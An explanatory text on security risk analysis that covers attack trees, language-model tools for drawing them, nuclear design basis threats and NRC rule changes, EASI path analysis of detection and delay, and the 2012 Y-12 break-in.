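Fixing one attack route raises the cost of an attack only as far as the cost of the next cheapest route. In Schneier's example of a safe, the cheapest attack without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner raises that person's pay until a bribe costs $80,000, the cheapest such attack becomes hiring thugs to make threats, for $60,000.

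A layer is worth more if it covers several routes. A motion detector inside the storeroom that misses one intruder in five would cut an intruder's chance of success to 1.2% through the door and 4% through the wall, if its misses were independent of the other layers' failures. It would not affect the storekeeper, who knows the code.

Attackers can bypass a defense without disabling it. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test on a car whose manufacturer had added a second radio system to its keyless entry. The new radio measured how far away the owner was, so that thieves could no longer relay the key's signal from a distance. The testers interfered with the measurement while the owner stood nearby. The car kept the old reading after the owner had left, so the relay attack worked again even though the new layer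 was still running.

### Adding defenses and accidents to the tree

Schneier's trees contain only attacks, so an analyst has to revise the values by hand to see what a countermeasure does. *Attack–Defense Trees*, by Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, lets the analyst place defensive measures at any level of the tree, including as a response to an attack on another defense. The owner of the storeroom can attach the motion detector to the door and the wall, put the thief's trick of covering the detector beneath it, and put a daily check of the detector beneath the trick. The position of a defense shows which routes it affects.

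Attack-fault trees combine accidents and deliberate acts in one diagram. *Quantitative Security and Safety Analysis with Attack-Fault Trees* (2017) introduced them for systems such as power plants and medical devices, where a breakdown and an intrusion can contribute to the same disaster. In Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's illustration, a bank robber needs the alarm off and the vault open. The alarm may be off because the robber hacked it or because of a power cut, which may be an accident or part of the attack. The vault may be open because someone cracked it or someone forgot to close it.

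In such a tree, it matters most whether the attacker can see the faults before acting. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg gives the example of a system that fails if either of its two components is disabled. A component is disabled only if it develops a fault, which has a 50% chance, and the attacker also spends 10 on attacking it. An attacker who must commit in advance can spend 10 for a 50% chance of success or 20 for a 75% chance. An attacker who can see which component is faulty has a 75% chance and never spends more than 10.

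The storeroom's power cut works the same way. In the fault tree, it had a 0.1% chance of happening on any night. A thief who lives across the street and is willing to wait for one has about a 31% chance of seeing it happen within a year, and the lock and the alarm will both be off that night.

In 2021, Budde and colleagues found no method that combined accidents, attacks and defenses in a single tree. Researchers have since built one. *Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (2025) applies it to spacecraft.

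### What the trees leave out

NASA's handbook warns that a fault tree covers only the faults its analyst considers realistic, and Schneier concedes that an analyst may always have forgotten an attack. An omission matters far more in an attack tree. A forgotten accident with a 0.01% chance adds only about 0.01 percentage points to the total. But suppose the storeroom has an unlocked roof hatch that a thief with $200 can get through 70% of the time. Every figure in the table is then wrong, and a thief with $600 has nearly twelve times the chance of success that the owner thought.

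Assigning values to the leaves is another problem. Engineers can count how often a pump fails, but Budde and colleagues call the probabilities of attack steps "very hard to know." Costs also vary with the attacker. O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, a passage from a handbook on securing servers, points out that cost estimates based on hiring experts do not apply to an intruder who is an expert, for whom time may be a better measure. It recommends drawing trees for several kinds of attacker.

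The attacker's best route often stays the same when an estimate is wrong. If the wall's true success rate is 15% or 30% instead of 20%, the thief with $1,000 still picks it, and the owner still knows what to repair. At 55%, the wall would also be a better choice than the storekeeper, so the thief with $5,000 would switch to it. An analyst with limited time should therefore check the estimates whose errors would change the attacker's choice. The calculated success rates are less reliable than the ranking of routes. They also depend on the assumption that the steps on a route succeed independently, which the analyst has to check for each type of attack.

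*An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025) argues that published accounts interpret leaves differently and that the method lacks a clear account of what its parts represent. The interpretation can affect the calculations, because "the storekeeper is in debt" is a circumstance that the thief either finds or does not, while "pay the storekeeper" is an action with a price.

Mauw and Oostdijk deliberately left out the order of the steps. Under the plain AND gate at the storeroom door, the thief's cost is $500 in any order. But a thief who tries the alarm first, for $200, and goes home if that fails will spend the other $300 only one time in five, for an average of $260. Starting with the lock would cost $360 on average. The plain gate also doesn't show whether steps happen in sequence or at the same time. Budde and colleagues point out that a single attacker who must deactivate an alarm and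 silence a dog needs the sum of the two times, whereas parts of a machine wear out simultaneously. Later versions of the trees have gates that put steps in order, but Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues left the efficient analysis of trees with both ordered gates and shared steps as an open problem. Determining whether guards would arrive before the thief had finished requires a separate calculation of timing along the route.

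### Trees drawn by AI systems

Experts take a long time to draw a good tree, and several groups have recently used language models to do it instead. They checked the results in different ways, and not all of the checks support the same conclusions.

The most demanding test was on cars. Yang and colleagues built DefenseWeaver, a tool that uses a language model to draw attack trees from a description of a vehicle's parts. They applied it to components in four cars and tried the routes it rated as reasonably feasible. Penetration testers, who attack a system with its owner's permission, confirmed 11 of them, including the one around the keyless-entry radio. The manufacturers and suppliers have since fixed them.

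Yang and colleagues also asked seven security professionals to draw trees for the four cars, a drone and a ship's navigation system. Each professional then scored all the trees except their own. The tool's trees scored about twice as high as the experts' for novelty and 44% higher for fitting the actual system, but only 6% higher for logic. The experts had treated two similar car models too much alike and missed an entry point that only one model had. A tool that reads every line of the parts list can help find branches that people forget. The penetration tests show that the 11 branches were real, but they cannot show that the trees were complete.

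Other groups relied on human reviewers. *SynAT* (2026) describes a tool that builds attack trees from online discussions. Security analysts at Huawei rejected 19 of 121 trees, 13 because the company's database already covered the attack and 6 because they were hard to follow. For fault trees, *JFTA-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models diagnose malfunctions, started from three trees drawn by experts. Two models drafted the rest, and experts reviewed them for logical errors, which left 126 trees. Reviewers can catch a bad gate or an unclear step, but they won't notice that a branch is missing if it never occurred to them.

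*ThreatForest* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon Web Services system that reads a program's source code and draws attack trees for it. On seven sample applications, a panel of AI raters gave the trees an average of 0.64, on a scale where 0.5 means acceptable and 0.75 good. A single request to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model the system also uses, scored 0.59. The system's main advantage was breadth, with an average of 240 attack steps per application against 87. Human experts reviewed the panel's judgments only to confirm them, and Leo and colleagues acknowledge that the AI raters may share blind spots with the AI that drew the trees.

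ThreatForest also assigns a probability to every step and combines these up the tree to estimate how likely an attacker is to reach each point. A formula calculates the step probabilities from features such as the step's depth in the tree and how closely its wording resembles a technique in a public catalog of attacks. The raters accepted only 29% of the matches to the catalog, and none of the inputs records how often anyone has succeeded at the step. A stronger model would probably draw better trees and match the catalog more accurately, but the probabilities would still need evidence from real attempts or tests.

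## Deciding which attacker the defense must stop

The owner of the storeroom could not say how often a theft would succeed without saying which thief, because the answer was 6% for one with $600 and 50% for one with $5,000. The same problem arises when the defense consists of people. Suppose the owner of a guarded site stages many mock attacks with teams of different sizes and gets these results:

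| Attackers | Guards stop them |
|---|---|
| 3 | 98% |
| 5 | 90% |
| 8 | 50% |
| 12 | 10% |

All four figures describe the same guards. An owner who reports that the site is "90% effective" is giving the figure for five attackers without stating the number of attackers. If a regulator requires 90%, the site passes when the official attacker is a team of five and fails badly when it is a team of eight. Someone has to choose which attacker the site must stop, and nuclear regulators have the most detailed written procedure for doing so.

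### How a government describes the attacker

A design basis threat is an official description of the attacker that a protected site must be able to defeat. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, explains how to write one in a 2021 guide for governments, *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*.

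Intelligence agencies, police and other authorities pool what they know about groups that might attack. For each group, they record its size, motives, weapons, explosives, tools, vehicles and money, its members' willingness to die, its knowledge of the site's layout and procedures, its skill at attacking computers, and whether it could get help from an employee. They then drop the groups that could not cause an unacceptable release of radiation and, more cautiously, those with neither the motive nor the intention to try. They sort the rest into types, adjust the resulting description of the attacker for policy reasons such as cost, and fit it to the particular site.

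The guide warns authorities not to exclude an attacker on the grounds that the site's present defenses would defeat it, since the operator could then remove those defenses as unnecessary. It also warns them not to combine the worst features of every group into one attacker, because the features should be ones that a real group could have together.

Each government chooses an authority to lead this work. That authority consults other agencies and the affected companies but makes the final decision. The regulator then gives the threat description to the site's operator, who turns it into specific attack scenarios and calculates whether the guards would arrive in time. For less dangerous material, a regulator may keep the threat information to itself and tell operators which measures to install.

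Some attackers are too strong for any company to fight, so the government has to set a level of capability above which it is mainly responsible for the response. The plant's operator may still have to help, but its defenses do not have to defeat such an attacker. The plant's success rate therefore does not cover attackers above that level, and an estimate of total risk also has to include what the government would do about them.

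The IAEA suggests reviewing the description every 12 to 18 months, and sooner after an event that changes the threat. A review does not have to end in a revision. If a new danger appears suddenly, a government can order extra measures that it has prepared for higher alert levels.

### The American description

The United States has one design basis threat for sabotage that would release radiation and another for the theft of material that could be used in a nuclear weapon. *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations, describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or be killed and know which equipment to destroy. They may attack in one or more groups, through one or more entrances, with silenced automatic weapons, explosives, incapacitating agents, and land or water vehicles. Plants must also prepare for vehicle bombs, boat bombs and cyberattacks.

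The public text does not state the number of attackers or the size of the bombs. Attackers therefore cannot look up what would be enough to win, but outsiders who hear that a plant passed its test also cannot tell which row of the table it passed.

### Insiders

An insider is someone with authorized access to a site or its sensitive information who could commit or assist an attack. Some insiders take a job to attack later, and others turn against their employer after years of honest work. The IAEA distinguishes passive insiders, who only provide information, from active ones, who might open a door or disable an alarm. It also considers whether an insider would use violence. The American rule requires nuclear plants to prepare for outsiders with inside help and, separately, for an internal threat.

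Insiders need their own category because they face fewer layers. Suppose an outsider must get past a fence, a gate search, a locked inner door and an alarm, and each independently misses one attempt in ten. The outsider succeeds once in 10,000 tries. An employee whose badge gets them past the fence, gate and inner door faces only the alarm and succeeds once in ten. A maintenance worker who can also switch off the alarm faces no layers. A passive insider leaves all four layers working but can tell outsiders which attack the layers handle worst, so a success rate measured with uninformed attackers no longer applies.

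### Changes since 2001

The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had design basis threats in its rules since 1979. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, it assumed a larger attacking force, according to *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (2026) by Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists and a longtime critic of the agency. The NRC imposed new requirements by order in April 2003 and wrote similar ones into its general rules with *Design Basis Threat* (2007).

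The NRC also tested plants more often. In a force-on-force exercise, a mock attacking team tries to reach a plant's safety equipment and simulate destroying enough of it to make the reactor core overheat. By 1998, the NRC had tested 57 plants, and the attackers had won at 27 of them, even though the owners had strengthened their defenses beforehand. Lyman puts the recent failure rate at about 5% to 10% a year. Because the exercises assumed a stronger attacker by then, the guards probably improved more than the drop suggests, unless the later exercises were easier in some other way.

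Some of these measures are now being loosened. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, directed the NRC to reduce unnecessary burdens in its security rules and respond to "credible risks." In October 2025, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobbying group, sent the NRC recommendations for revising the design basis threat. According to Simonian's *Summary of February 05, 2026, Closed Meeting with the Nuclear Energy Institute* (2026), NRC staff then discussed the letter with the institute and several plant owners. Neither the letter nor the account of the discussion is public. The NRC (2026) cited the executive order as the reason for another closed meeting on the subject in June.

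In April 2026, the commissioners decided that by 2028 the NRC will stop running the mock attacks and will instead observe while plant owners run them. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) quotes Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, as saying that the agency will still choose the target and that owners will add realism because they know their plants better. The NRC will also stop labeling the results "effective" or "ineffective," which Groom expects will shift attention from winning to learning. Lyman objects that owners who help plan an attack on their own guards can tilt it in the guards' favor. Groom may be right that both sides will learn more, but nobody can calculate a success rate without recorded wins and losses.

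In June, the NRC proposed broader changes in *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026). Reactors would still have to protect against the design basis threat, but the goal would change from preventing significant core damage and sabotage of spent fuel to preventing a release of radiation above a set dose. Reactors would no longer need at least ten armed responders, and with the commission's approval they could rely entirely on the police. Some sites that store only spent fuel could stop defending against the design basis threat.

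The NRC estimates that the proposal would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, almost all of it for the industry. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said in Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026) that the old rules reflected past threats and technologies. The Union of Concerned Scientists criticizes the new goal, warning in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that guards would no longer have to prevent an attack that released more radiation than the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The NRC had already said that existing plants could comply by continuing to prevent core damage. Either way, a plant's success rate against the same attacker could rise without any change in its guards, because some attacks that now count as failures for the defense would count as successes.

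### The dispute over attack probabilities

A design basis threat specifies the attacker a defense must stop, but not the probability that this attacker will come. Engineers who estimate the risk of accidents do multiply by such a probability, and after 2001 the United States government tried to do the same for terrorism. The Department of Homeland Security used a common formula in which risk is threat (the probability of an attack) times vulnerability (the probability that it succeeds) times consequence.

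Risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox criticized the formula in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks* (2008), partly because its three factors are correlated. For example, suppose experts correctly judge that a gang has a 20% chance of building a working bomb and a 20% chance of attacking. Multiplying these gives a 4% chance of a successful attack. But if the gang secretly tests its bomb and attacks only if it works, the chance is 20%, five times the product.

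A second objection concerns how the attacker chooses a target. Suppose a government must protect a harbor and a rail tunnel, and a successful attack on either would cost $100 million. Analysts think an attacker would choose the harbor 80% of the time. The government has enough guards to cut an attack's chance of success from 100% to 10% at one place, or to 50% at both.

| Where the guards go | Expected loss per attack, by the 80% estimate | Loss if the attacker looks first |
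|---|---|---|
| All at the harbor | $28 million | $100 million |
| All at the tunnel | $82 million | $100 million |
| Half at each | $50 million | $50 million |

The estimate favors guarding the harbor. But an attacker who sees the guards goes to the tunnel, so acting on the estimate makes it false. The same happens if the attacker never visits either place but reads the analysts' report. *Nature plays with dice – terrorists do not* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) concludes more generally that a defender facing chance events should spend where the money most reduces the expected loss, while a defender facing an opponent who chooses should keep reducing the worst remaining loss. In this example, that means dividing the guards.

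In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), Ezell, von Winterfeldt and colleagues defended the use of probabilities in assessing terrorism risk. They were responding to critics including a committee of the National Academies, which had faulted the Department of Homeland Security's bioterrorism assessment for treating terrorists' decisions as chance events. They argued that a probability can describe the defender's uncertainty about a deliberate act, as Littlewood and Strigini had argued about computer intrusions. They also argued that no single method would be enough.

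On that view, the analysts in the example should have estimated the attacker's choice separately for each arrangement of guards, not before deciding where to put them. Suppose they think there is a 90% chance that the attacker will look first and a 10% chance that the old 80% estimate will hold. The expected loss with all the guards at the harbor is then about $93 million, and the probabilistic approach also favors dividing them. Putting all the guards at the harbor is better only if the chance that the attacker looks first is below about 31%.

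In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011), Gerald Brown and Cox raised a problem that this repair does not solve. Attackers gather information before they act, so even unbiased experts may assign probabilities that differ from the ones the attackers act on. They recommended choosing defenses that do well against many possible attackers. Lyman illustrates the problem with a case from the official report on the 2001 attacks, in which Al Qaeda's planners considered a nuclear plant near New York and rejected it partly because they mistakenly thought the airspace was protected. An analyst would have had to know about that mistake to predict their choice.

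The critics are right about where to put the guards, because a watching attacker can exploit any fixed estimate. The defenders have a stronger case on whether to pay for guards at all, since that depends on how likely an attack is. In *Should We Protect Commercial Airplanes Against Surface-to-Air Missile Attacks by Terrorists?*, von Winterfeldt and O'Sullivan (2006) avoided part of the difficulty by asking how likely an attack would have to be for a defense to be worth its cost. If guards at both the harbor and the tunnel cost $3 million a year and would halve the $100 million loss from an attack, they pay for themselves when the chance of an attack exceeds 6% a year. Judging whether the chance is above or below 6% is easier than estimating it exactly, but the calculation still overstates the guards' value if they merely divert the attacker to an airport.

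### What a fixed attacker settles and what it hides

When the regulator, the operator and the testers all assume the same attacker, they can compare plants and rerun a test after a repair. They can also measure a defense without agreeing on how likely an attack is.

That judgment still affects the description when the authorities drop a group for lack of motive, and again when they adjust the assumed attacker for cost. The IAEA acknowledges that weighing costs against benefits may lower the attacker's assumed capabilities. A government may have good reasons for not spending more, but a plant that passes after such an adjustment has met a standard that partly reflects its budget. At the site with the four test results, an owner who couldn't afford to beat eight attackers would benefit more from having the official number set at five than from another year of training.

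The description of the attacker also goes out of date. The American rule gives the attackers land and water vehicles, and Lyman notes that the NRC has never required plants to defend against jets or drones. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Decision Leaves U.S. Nuclear Plants Vulnerable to Terrorist Drones* (2019) reported that the agency declined to require a defense against drones that year after a two-year review. The NRC has required plants to report drone sightings since 2024, and Moltzen (2026), in *NRC Records*, counted 67 reports from February 2024 to March 2026. One night in March 2026, according to the NRC's log, drone activity at the Byron plant in Illinois lasted more than two hours. A sighting is not an attack, and some of the pilots may have been hobbyists. But a fence does not stop a drone, and a test that uses only ground attackers cannot show whether the guards would.

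Even when the official description of the attacker is up to date, a defense that stops that attacker may fail against a slightly stronger one. Suppose the official attacker is a team of five, and two sites each stop such a team 90% of the time. The first has many guards and would still stop a team of seven 80% of the time. The second depends on a steel door that withstands the explosives five people can carry but not what seven can, so it would stop the larger team only 20% of the time. Both sites do equally well against the official attacker, so an assessor can tell them apart only by testing them against a somewhat stronger one.

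## Timing detection and delay along an attacker's path

Few barriers last forever against people with tools, so guards have to arrive before the barrier fails. Path analysis is a way to calculate whether they would arrive in time. The analyst follows an attacker along one route, adds up the time the remaining steps would take, and checks whether an alarm would ring early enough for responders to get there first.

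Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, a United States government laboratory that has long worked on protecting nuclear sites, developed a widely used version in the 1970s. Bennett (1977) presented it in *EASI* (Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption) as a method simple enough to run on a programmable pocket calculator. Garcia (2001) gave it a chapter in *The Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, a textbook for security engineers and managers.

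### Detection, delay and response

*Nuclear Power Plant Security Assessment Technical Manual* (Whitehead, Potter and O'Connor, 2007), a Sandia guide for designers of new plants, divides the work of a protection system into detection, delay and response. An attacker is detected only when a sensor reacts, the signal reaches someone, and that person judges the alarm genuine. Delay is the time that fences, locks and walls add to the attack. Response is what the guards do to stop the attack. They must first interrupt it by getting enough people to the right place in time, and then neutralize the attackers by killing or capturing them or driving them off.

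Delay helps only after the attacker has been detected, and detection helps only if enough delay remains for guards to respond. If nobody knows that a burglar is in the building, no guards will come during the ten hours he spends drilling through a wall. Even an alarm that never fails is too late if it first rings as he picks up the money.

Neither the total delay on a route nor the total chance of detection is a good measure of its protection. An attacker may rush without trying to avoid detection, or move slowly to avoid notice. Whitehead and colleagues combine the two measures through the critical detection point, the last place on the route where a detected attacker would still need more time to finish than the responders need to respond. The probability of interruption, PI, is the chance that the defenders have detected the attacker by that point. To calculate PI, Whitehead and colleagues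 assume that the attacker moves slowly up to the critical detection point and rushes from there.

The calculation leaves out deterrence because it is extremely hard to measure. A site that nobody has attacked may have deterred attackers or may never have interested any.

### A fence, a door and a vault

Suppose a fence surrounds a building that contains a vault. After getting through the fence, an attacker needs 20 seconds to cross the yard, 90 to break through the building's door and 240 to open the vault. A sensor on the fence detects half of all intruders as they come through, and a sensor on the door detects 80% as they start work on it. Responders need 300 seconds to reach the vault after an alarm.

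| Place of the alarm | Chance of detection | Attacker's remaining work | Responders arrive in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 50% | 350 seconds | Yes |
| Door | 80% | 330 seconds | Yes |
| Vault | Any | 240 seconds | No |

The door is the critical detection point. If the fence and door sensors miss independently, an attacker gets past both 10% of the time (0.5 × 0.2), so the probability of interruption (PI) is 90%.

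Suppose the owner adds a vault sensor that never misses. The chance that every sensor misses the attacker drops from 10% to zero, but the probability of interruption (PI) stays at 90% because responders to a vault alarm arrive a minute after the vault is open.

PI also depends on when a sensor reacts. If the door sensor is a switch that trips only when the door opens, its alarm leaves 240 seconds instead of 330, and PI falls to 50%. Bennett and Sasser (1978), in *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators*, tell users to count such a sensor as part of the attacker's next task.

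Suppose an attacker brings tools that halve the time needed at the door and the vault. After the fence, this attacker has 20 + 45 + 120 = 185 seconds of work left. The responders still need 300 seconds, so even a fence alarm comes too late and PI is zero. Both sensors still detect as many intruders as before, so testing them would not reveal the problem.

The layers in this example depend on one another through time. A shorter delay at the vault makes the fence sensor useless, even if the vault and the sensor are far apart and made by different companies. The attacker can get the same result by slowing the responders. A truck that blocks their road for a minute raises their response time to 360 seconds, more than the 350 seconds of work left after the fence.

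The table shows how several changes would affect PI against each attacker.

| Change to the site | PI, ordinary tools | PI, better tools |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0% |
| Add a perfect vault sensor | 90% | 0% |
| Fence sensor detects 90% instead of 50% | 98% | 0% |
| Responders need 180 seconds | 90% | 50% |
| Responders need 150 seconds | 90% | 90% |

Faster responders are the only option in the table that helps against the attacker with better tools, but they look like a waste of money if the owner considers only the attacker with ordinary tools.

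### Finding the weakest path

The calculation so far covers only one route. To find the others, analysts draw an adversary sequence diagram, which shows the areas an attacker must cross, from outside the site to the target, and every way of getting from each area to the next. With three ways through the fence, four into the building and two into the vault, a site has 24 paths. Analysts calculate PI for each one, and the path with the lowest PI is the critical path. They use its PI for the whole site because an attacker who has studied the site can choose that path.

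Suppose the building also has a loading dock, with a sensor as good as the one on the door but a shutter that takes only 30 seconds to cut. An attacker who goes that way has 20 + 30 + 240 = 290 seconds of work left after the fence, ten seconds less than the responders need. PI is therefore zero for the dock and for the site as a whole, even though PI through the front door is still 90%.

Whitehead and colleagues recommend balanced protection, in which an attacker meets equally effective measures on every path. They don't think perfect balance is possible or even desirable, since some walls are thick for structural reasons. But they warn against putting a flimsy fire door in a two-foot-thick reinforced concrete wall, or a costly vault door in a wall that an attacker can get through with hand tools in seconds.

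The critical path can change with the attacker. An insider may start at any point along a path, so an employee who already works next to the vault faces only the vault's 240-second delay, and the responders will arrive too late. A path that is safe against theft may also be unsafe against sabotage, or the reverse. A thief has to get out with the stolen material, which gives the guards more time, whereas a saboteur only has to reach the target and destroy it.

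Software can search all the paths in a diagram of a site. One example is SAVI, a Sandia program that Whitehead and colleagues describe. The user enters the diagram, the type of attacker and the response time. SAVI then uses a database of delay times and detection rates from performance tests to find the critical detection point on each path, and reports the most vulnerable path. However, the diagram, like an attack tree, contains only the routes that the analyst thought of.

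### What the full EASI model adds

Attackers and guards are sometimes faster or slower than average, so the 30-second margin in the fence and door calculation does not guarantee success. To account for this variation, EASI uses an average and a standard deviation, a measure of spread, for every delay and for the response time. It also uses the probability that an alarm message reaches the responders.

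For each sensor, the program then estimates the chance that the responders would arrive in time if that sensor raised the alarm. Bennett and Sasser approximate it with the formula

P(in time) = e^(1.7μ/σ) ÷ (1 + e^(1.7μ/σ))

where μ is the average margin, the attacker's remaining work minus the response time, and σ is the standard deviation of that margin. If the average margin is zero, the responders arrive in time half the time.

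The probability of interruption is the sum over all the sensors:

PI = Σ P(in time) × P(detection) × P(communication) × P(no earlier alarm got through)

Suppose the standard deviation of every time on the imaginary path is 30% of its average. For a fence alarm, the average margin is 50 seconds with a standard deviation of about 119 seconds, so the responders arrive in time in only 67% of cases. For a door alarm, they arrive in time in 61% of cases. If every message gets through, PI is 0.5 × 0.67 plus 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.61, or about 58%. If one message in twenty fails, PI drops to about 56%. The perfect vault sensor, which previously added nothing, now adds about three percentage points because the responders sometimes arrive in time. PI for the attacker with better tools, who previously always succeeded, is now about 9%.

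Bennett and Sasser give an example with the same lesson. A saboteur climbs a fence, crosses a yard under a television camera that has a 30% chance of detecting intruders, and breaks through two locked doors with sensors that detect 97% of them. The guards need about four minutes to arrive. PI is only 35%, because an alarm at the outer door leaves them 3.6 minutes and one at the inner door leaves six seconds. If the camera's chance of detection rises to 80%, PI rises to 75%. If instead the guards arrive in two minutes, PI rises to 91%.

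In Sandia National Laboratories' *Path Analysis* (2011), a training exercise about a made-up site, students start with a probability of interruption (PI) of 54%. A faster response raises it to 88%, and extra delay at the target raises it to 99%. They then add another fence sensor, and PI stays at 99%.

Some of the model's assumptions favor the defender. EASI treats the delays as independent, so a slow vault often makes up for a quick door, but an attacker with better tools gets through both quickly. The model also assumes that each alarm message gets through or fails independently. In the simple version of the path, with no spread in the times, the model would put PI at 85% if the radio fails in one attack out of ten. PI is 81% if a radio that is dead when the fence alarm rings is still dead when the door alarm rings, and zero if the attacker brings a jammer.

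Other simplifications may favor the attacker. Robinson, Wyss and Hendrickson, also of Sandia, point out that the traditional measure of delay adds up the times for separate tasks and takes little account of how people lose efficiency when they do many in a row. An attacker who has just sawed through a door may be slower at the vault than one who comes to it fresh.

Later methods try to account better for variation in the times. Ozkutuk and Chirayath (2023), in *Vulnerability Assessment of a Physical Protection System Design*, simulated attacks along many paths with randomly varying times and let the critical detection point move. On the imaginary path, that point would sometimes be at the fence and sometimes at the vault. Such a simulation shows how often a small margin disappears. Its accuracy is still limited by the delay times the analyst supplies, which depend on the tools the attacker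 is assumed to have.

### Winning the fight

If the responders arrive in time, they still have to win. The probability of neutralization, PN, is the chance that they defeat the attackers once they have interrupted them. The probability that the whole system is effective, PE, is the product of the two:

PE = PI × PN

If PI is 90% and PN is 80%, PE is 72%. The product is lower than either figure because the defense needs both interruption and neutralization, so they aren't layers like the warehouse's guard and patrol, either of which could stop a burglar. Multiplying the two probabilities doesn't assume independence, because PN applies only to attacks that the responders have interrupted.

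PN is harder to estimate than PI. Whitehead and colleagues write that there is no accepted standard method for calculating PN. Analysts use expert opinion, map exercises, simple formulas or computer war games in which people control the guards and attackers. The manual illustrates random simulation with one guard and one attacker who shoot at each other, each with a 50% chance of hitting, until at least one is hit. The guard wins two times out of three because the manual also counts the rounds in which both are hit as wins for the guard.

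Both probabilities also depend on the size of the attacking team. Responders have interrupted an attack only when enough of them have arrived. In one of the manual's examples, two guards are at the scene immediately, two more arrive within a minute, and a team of five arrives after three minutes. The first four might be enough against one saboteur. If a larger team requires all nine, the response time rises to three minutes, and PI falls along with PN.

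### Checking the estimates with mock attacks

Analysts can test parts of the calculation separately. Testers can climb a fence a hundred times to see how often the sensor reacts, or time a crew as it cuts through a door. These tests cost much less than a mock attack on the whole site, but they don't show whether the parts work together.

The NRC's force-on-force exercises at nuclear plants test detection and delay together. Each site has a force-on-force inspection every three years, normally with two exercises. NRC inspectors first study the site's defenses and play out attacks on a model of it. They then write scenarios aimed at its weaknesses, with help from members of the military's Special Operations Command. Mock attackers carry these out with simulated weapons and explosives against a special shift of guards, while the regular shift protects the plant.

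The latest results are in the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, submitted in June 2026. In 2025, the NRC conducted 33 exercises at 17 power plants and one fuel facility, and canceled three others, two because of weather and one because of the government shutdown. It rated 30 exercises effective, one marginal and two ineffective. In a marginal exercise, the guards keep the attackers from destroying a complete set of vital equipment, but the attackers simulate destroying part of it.

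| Year | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffective exercises | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The NRC classified the findings from all eight of these as having very low security significance.

The 2025 results give a success rate of 91%. Even if all the sites were equally good, 33 exercises would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 76% to 98%. Two exercises are very weak evidence about a single site, because guards who win only 70% of the time would still win both about half the time. Whitehead and colleagues also object that a site usually holds too few exercises to estimate a probability with much confidence.

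The results are also hard to compare with a calculated PE. The inspectors aim at weaknesses, so the guards face harder attacks than they would from someone who chose a route at random. But the guards also know that an exercise is taking place, so they are unlikely to ignore an alarm or mistake an attacker for a repairman. An exercise can show whether responders are fast enough and fight well enough, but it is a poor test of whether they would believe an alarm on an ordinary night.

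This evidence will soon be even more limited, because once plant owners take over the exercises, the NRC plans to observe only one at each inspection instead of running two.

### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, processes and stores uranium for American nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy, which owns it, planned to spend about $150 million on its security in 2012. Before dawn on July 28 that year, three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences and reached the building that holds the highly enriched uranium. They defaced its wall and hammered on it. One of them later said they had been on the site for at least two hours, according to Oak Ridge Today (2012), though an official declined to comment on the time.

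The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) found that the guards knew at once that several alarms had gone off, but nobody promptly sent an officer to look. An officer inside the building checked the area with a movable camera, against the rules, and did not notice the intruders even though they were visible on it. Another silenced a local alarm without looking outside. Guards who heard the hammering assumed it came from maintenance workers, who often turned up at night without warning. The officer who finally drove to the scene noticed the intruders only when they walked up to the vehicle to surrender.

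The causes of these mistakes affected several layers. A fixed camera covering the place where the intruders entered had been out of service for about six months. When equipment was broken, Y-12 relied on officers to check alarms in person. A senior official thought that overuse of this practice, together with false alarms, might have made the officers complacent. *Insights for Critical Alarm-Based Warning Systems from a Risk Analysis* (Dillon, Burns and John, 2018) reports that the site had hundreds of false alarms a month. It calls the problem alarm fatigue, which is also common in hospitals, where nurses stop noticing the monitors.

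In path analysis terms, Y-12 had sensing without detection. Suppose each of three fences has a sensor that reacts to 90% of intruders. If the sensors are independent, at least one reacts 99.9% of the time. But if false alarms have led the people monitoring them to dismiss every alarm on half of all nights, the chance of detection is about 50%, and a fourth fence sensor would barely improve it. Dillon and colleagues point out that testers can usually estimate how often a sensor reacts, but the chance that a guard will mistake an intruder for a repairman is much harder to estimate.

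The defenses also provided less delay than planned, because the builders had dropped a barrier around the uranium building before finishing the building in 2008. One official told the Inspector General that the building was strong enough without the barrier, while others blamed the budget. The intruders never got inside, so the break-in does not show how long the building would have held out against thieves with explosives.

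The site's quarterly reports gave good ratings, but they relied on the contractors' own assessments. A review two months before the break-in found a high probability of detecting intruders, but it had looked only at the alarm system. Managers received a daily list of broken equipment, but nobody worked out the combined effect of the failures. One company maintained the alarms and cameras, while another supplied the guards.

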